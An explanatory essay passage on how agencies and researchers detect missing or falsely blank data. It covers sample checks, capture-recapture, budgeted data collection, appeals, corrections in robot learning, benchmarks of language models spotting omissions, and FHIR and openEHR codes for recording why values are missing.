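They also predict that such AI will not be better than people at choosing credible assumptions, but their evidence for this is weaker. It consists largely of their finding that published machine-learning methods usually fill gaps as if the data were MAR. But a language model can also use the outside knowledge needed here, such as the instructions assessors followed or the fact that teenagers may hide their weight, and it might use this knowledge better than a statistician would. Dominitz and Manski allow that a different kind of AI might one day find a better way to decide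 under uncertainty.

They claim that solving missing data problems takes credible assumptions or a different type of data, not that the problems are insoluble. For example, administrative records may contain the incomes of people who leave the income question on a survey blank.

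## What second sources and people can detect

The home-care agency can't tell a true "no" for diabetes from a false one by studying its own files. Its clients usually know whether they have diabetes, and so do their doctors and pharmacists. Asking them costs more than running a program over the files, so the agency has to decide whom to ask and about which blanks.

### Checking a sample of blanks

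Suppose a branch has 1,000 clients, 60 of them with recorded diabetes. The agency picks 200 of the other 940 at random, telephones them or their doctors, and finds that 30, or 15%, have diabetes. If $R$ is the number of recorded cases, $B$ the number of blanks and $q$ the share of checked blanks that were false, then

$$\hat N = R + qB, \qquad \text{recording rate} = \frac{R}{R+qB}$$

The branch has about 60 + 0.15 × 940 = 201 clients with diabetes and has recorded 30% of them. Allowing for chance in a sample of 200, the recording rate could be from about 24% to 39%. The agency also corrects 30 files through the calls, but about 111 false blanks remain, and it doesn't know whose they are.

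Small samples often miss rare conditions, as in the Madrid study of type 1 diabetes codes. If 200 checks find no unrecorded epilepsy, about 15 of the branch's clients could still have it.

The result also depends on the source. Medical notes won't include an illness that no doctor looked for, and they can leave out what the patient said. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 notes by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts. The standard was strict, since a good note can leave out much of a conversation. Still, the comparison shows why a telephone call may reveal more than a review of the notes.

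A call can also reveal that the form lacks a field it needs, if the caller asks an open question. A caller who asks only about the diabetes box won't hear that the client's daughter is moving away.

If a computer can match the second source to every record, the agency doesn't need a sample. HMRC's payroll check cleared 5,327 parents this way.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

With a second list, an agency can estimate how many cases are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark and release one catch of fish, then see what share of the next catch is marked.

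Suppose a pharmacy supplies diabetes medicines to 120 of the branch's clients, and 36 of them are among the 60 with recorded diabetes. The pharmacy's list therefore includes 60% of the recorded clients. If it also includes 60% of all clients with diabetes, there must be 120/0.6 = 200 of them. In general,

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of people on both. The two lists contain 144 different people, so about 56 clients with diabetes are on neither.

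The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. That is often false, because people who see a doctor regularly tend to end up on both:

| Clients with diabetes | True number | Agency's list | Pharmacy's list | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor regularly | 100 | 50 | 90 | 45 |
| Rarely see a doctor | 100 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 120 | 48 |

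The estimate is now 60 × 120/48 = 150, which implies that 18 people are on neither list when the true number is 68. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct answer of 100 in each, but the agency can do this only if it knows which clients rarely see a doctor.

Matching errors push the estimate the other way. If misspelt names hid six of the 36 matches in the original example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 240. With three or more lists, analysts can model how the lists depend on each other, but they still have to assume something about people who are on none of the lists. Clients with undiagnosed diabetes cannot appear on either list, so the estimate leaves them out.

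### Choosing which blanks to check

*Collecting data when missingness is unknown* (Wu, Dahlem and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to spend a limited budget on checking zeros for a model already in use. A hospital or insurer may not be able to retrain the model, but it can pay for check-ups, questionnaires or chart reviews that replace doubtful zeros with true values.

A check is most useful if it is likely to change the value and if that change would move the prediction far and make it more accurate. Without knowing the truth, the hospital can calculate only how far the prediction would move, so the method ranks zeros by that distance.

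The distance can depend on the patient's other zeros, which may also be false. Suppose a patient has zeros for diabetes and kidney disease. Diabetes alone would add 2 points to the predicted risk, kidney disease alone would add 1, and both together would add 6. Diabetes therefore adds 2 points if the hospital discovers it first and 5 if kidney disease is already on file, an average of 3.5. The average for kidney disease is 2.5. These averages over every possible order are called Shapley values. A standard algorithm then chooses the checks with the greatest total value that the budget allows:

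$$\max_{o} \sum_{i,j} V_{ij}\,o_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,o_{ij} < b$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the value of checking field $j$ for patient $i$, $C_{ij}$ is the cost, $b$ is the budget, and $o_{ij}$ is 1 if the hospital pays for the check and 0 if not.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on hospital records. They took 500 patients with many recorded conditions, hid at least half of the values in each field on average, and revealed them in the order each method chose. Averaged over the whole process, the model's gain in accuracy was 73.7% larger than with random checking for predicting death or a move to intensive care within 12 hours, 90.9% larger for a return to the emergency department within three days, and 79.5% larger for intensive care alone. Ranking each zero without considering the others gave gains 48% to 60% larger than random checking. All the methods end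 at the same accuracy once every zero has a true value, so the benefit is reaching most of that accuracy with fewer checks.

The researchers hid values at random in this test and did not pay for any real check-ups. The method treats every zero as equally likely to be false, so in a well-recorded field most checks would confirm the zero. Wu and colleagues suggest multiplying each value by the estimated chance that the zero is false.

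A harder problem is that the ranking relies on the model's own weights. Akpinar and colleagues showed that under-reporting shrinks the weight of the field it affects. A ranking from a model trained on such data could therefore direct checks away from the fields that most need them, and it would never direct checks to a field the model doesn't use.

### Appeals, complaints and notes

People affected by a decision may know a relevant fact that nobody thought to put on the form. A single case can expose a fault, as Ethel Jacobs's did with the missing diabetes factor in Arkansas.

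The number of appeals is much less informative. Suppose that 80% of people who get a wrong decision read the letter, half of those realise there is a mistake, 30% of those think an appeal could succeed, and half of those file one in time. Only 6% appeal. An agency with 60 appeals could then have made 1,000 wrong decisions, but the same 60 appeals could come from 100 wrong decisions if most people appealed:

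$$60 = 1{,}000 \times 6\% = 100 \times 60\%$$

The 196 appeals in Arkansas came from about 5% of the people who lost hours, so they are a poor guide to the other decisions. To estimate the error rate, an agency would have to reopen a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody appealed.

A sudden increase in complaints is better evidence than a low total, but it comes late. HMRC had already suspended thousands of payments by the time parents' calls led it to stop opening enquiries, so complaints are a poor substitute for a check beforehand.

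Staff comments can also reveal gaps in a form. If several assessors type "double amputee" beside a "no" for foot problems, the form probably lacks an answer they need. An agency could, with little effort, search its comments for facts that match no field. This works only if the form has room for comments and staff use it.

### When no weights explain a correction

Corrections can show that an objective lacks a feature. Take the visit planner that scores only visits and miles. Its manager replaces one plan with another that has the same number of visits and one more mile. The next day the manager replaces a plan with one that has the same number of visits and five fewer miles. A weighted sum can explain these choices only if each chosen plan scores higher than the one it replaced:

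$$\theta^\top \bigl(f(\text{chosen}) - f(\text{rejected})\bigr) > 0$$

The extra mile requires a positive weight on miles, and the five saved miles require a negative one. No weights satisfy both, so if the manager is consistent, something else must matter, such as familiar carers. From the first correction alone, the planner could have concluded that the manager prefers longer routes.

Starting in 2018, Andreea Bobu and others applied this idea to robots. When a person pushes the robot's arm to correct it, the robot estimates which weights would best explain the push, and how well. If even the best weights explain it badly, the robot changes its objective very little. But it can't easily distinguish a missing feature from a clumsy push, and it doesn't learn what the missing feature is. The test can also fail to detect a missing feature if it always accompanies a recorded one. If clients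 got their usual carer only on shorter routes, a weight on miles would explain every correction.

*Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October 2026, addresses an easier case, in which the robot measures a feature but the person neglected it while demonstrating the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant features near zero. It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features and asks which movement in each pair is better. It can also tell the person what to look at.

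In simulations, a robot arm carried a cup or a kitchen utensil past obstacles after ten demonstrations. Across 20 set-ups, the method outperformed a standard way of choosing questions by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest difference, 30.8%, came after four questions in a set-up with two neglected features.

In a study with 12 people, discarding the misleading lessons and explaining the questions each improved the reward the robot learned, and the two worked better together. The researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study didn't test whether it could identify that feature itself. In simulation, a wrong diagnosis made the robot discard good information. When only one feature was neglected, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because people who looked only at that feature gave the robot no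 information about how to balance it against the others.

The robot can still ask only about features on its list. For example, if it is carrying a knife, it can ask how far to stay from the cat only if someone has put distance to the cat on the list.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models could review forms and specifications far more cheaply than people can, but in tests they have been much better at finding errors in a text than at detecting what it leaves out.

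In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The best of the 14 models averaged 71.2% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. It scored 95.4% on sequences of numbers but 30.9% on changes to computer code. Three models asked to find inserted lines rather than missing ones scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Marking the gaps with placeholders raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attach to where text is missing.

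The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists no model released after 2025, so it has no scores for current models. A model that can run code could also solve the task with an ordinary file-comparison program, but someone reviewing a form has no complete version to compare it with.

Fox and colleagues studied a case closer to real review, in which a model compares a medical note with the transcript of the consultation. The lead author works for Composo, a company that uses such a checker. The researchers removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. Eight versions of the checker scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

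Rewording the question helped little, but splitting it into smaller questions helped. "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" gives the model something specific to look for, which "Is anything missing?" does not. A program that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt with the same procedure, given to a model with time to reason, caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. People may do no better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, whether or not the errors were omissions.

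The eight checkers ran without extra reasoning and might have done better with it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that models reviewing answer keys noticed planted extra answers six to seven times as often as planted omissions. In a related test, GPT-5.1 was much worse at listing all the correct answers than at judging them one by one. Reasoning almost closed that gap where a simple rule defined the answers, but it did not reliably help models write complete sets of software tests.

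Another approach is to learn from past practice which facts matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. Checking a new summary costs 3 to 13 cents. But the method would probably not flag a missing fact if clinicians habitually left it out too.

Missing requirements are even harder to detect. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) deleted requirements from software descriptions but left the code that implemented them. They then asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which behaviours the description no longer covered. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.49 out of 1, and organising the code for the models raised the best score to 0.56. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge written engineering requirements. The best Anthropic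 model found a median of 47% of the problems that experts had identified and raised false alarms on 11% of the rest. Newer models weren't consistently better.

A model that notices a gap may also fail to ask about it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that models recognise that information is missing but underestimate how much, and often stop asking too early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models worked on office tasks with incomplete instructions and could ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

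In these tests, models from 2026 typically found half or fewer of the omissions, even when another document contained the missing fact. Stronger models have since appeared and may do better. None of the tests covered a benefits form, where the missing fact may not be written anywhere.

The results suggest that, instead of asking a model what is missing from such a form, a reviewer would do better to ask it about each question in turn, "For whom would this have no true answer?" For the question about foot problems, an obvious answer is someone without feet. This method wouldn't reveal that the form ignores the daughter who helps at night, because no question concerns relatives. To find such omissions, the model could invent a hundred varied clients and try to fill in the form for each. An agency should first test both methods on forms with known gaps.

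### Recording why a value is missing

A schema can also ask for the reason when a value is missing. HL7 (2025) lists 15 codes for this in FHIR, its standard for exchanging health records. They cover most of the situations in which the home-care agency might find a blank:

| What the blank stands for | FHIR code |
|---|---|
| False | None needed, if the field permits "no" |
| Unknown | "Asked but unknown" |
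| Never asked | "Not asked" |
| Not yet entered | "Temporarily unknown" |
| Not applicable | "Not applicable" |
| No field for it | "Unsupported", if the receiving system has the field |

There are also codes for a person who declined to answer, a test that nobody performed, and information that someone withheld for privacy.

openEHR, another standard for health records, separates three kinds of statement. A clinician can record that a patient has a penicillin allergy, that the patient has no known penicillin allergy, or that no information is available. openEHR's *Absence of information* defines the last of these and warns that it is accurate only at the time of recording. The clinician can add a reason, such as that the patient is unconscious, but the reason is optional.

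The rules for patient summaries, which doctors can use when treating someone they don't know, are stricter in places. HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* requires a summary with no entries for allergies, health problems or medicines to include a reason. Software can leave out other sections when it has no data. It also leaves out an optional field whether the information doesn't exist, is private or isn't relevant, so the doctor who receives the summary can't tell why it's missing.

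The international standard for these summaries, ISO 27269:2025, also requires a reason when the history of procedures is missing, according to *FHIR International Patient Summary*. IHE, an organisation that specifies how health systems should apply such standards, has asked HL7 to bring its guide into line with the standard.

These specifications contain no figures on how often staff give a reason for missing data or choose the right one. A required code may not mean that anyone looked for the data, because software can insert "unavailable" automatically.

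Even an accurate code for why a value is missing helps only if someone has thought of the field. The Arkansas assessor could have marked foot problems as "not applicable", much like Codd's I-mark, but no code can explain why there is no question about relatives, because there is no field to attach the code to. "Unsupported" covers a field that one system lacks and another has, so someone must already have thought of that field.

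### The methods compared

The table includes the methods that use only the data and the schema. The costs are rough judgements.

| Method | What it can find | What it needs | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Missing required fields, forbidden values | Written rules | False values that the rules permit | Very low |
| Search for placeholders | Entries such as 999 or a repeated date | Someone to review the results | A false "no" | Low |
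| Little's test | Gaps that are not purely accidental | Visible gaps | Whether the data are MAR or MNAR | Very low |
| Comparing sites or dates | Local or sudden changes in recording | Several sites or periods | Gaps that are the same everywhere | Low |
| Bounds | How much the gaps could matter | The share of values missing | Which records are wrong | Very low |
| Checking a sample of blanks | The share of blanks that are false | A better source | Facts that source also lacks | Medium to high |
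| Capture-recapture | The number of cases on neither list | Two independent lists with matched names | Who those people are | Low to medium |
| Targeted collection | False zeros that would change predictions | A model and money for checks | Fields the model ignores | High |
| Appeals, complaints and notes | Facts for which there is no field | People who notice the fault and report it | Errors that nobody reports | Low |
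| Corrections that no weights explain | That an objective lacks something | Several consistent corrections | What the missing feature is | Medium |
| Review by a language model | Some omissions, more with a list to check | A form or text, preferably with a second source | Half or more of the omissions in most tests | Very low |
| Recorded reasons | Why a field is empty | A field for the fact and honest entries | Facts nobody foresaw | Low per entry, but continuous |
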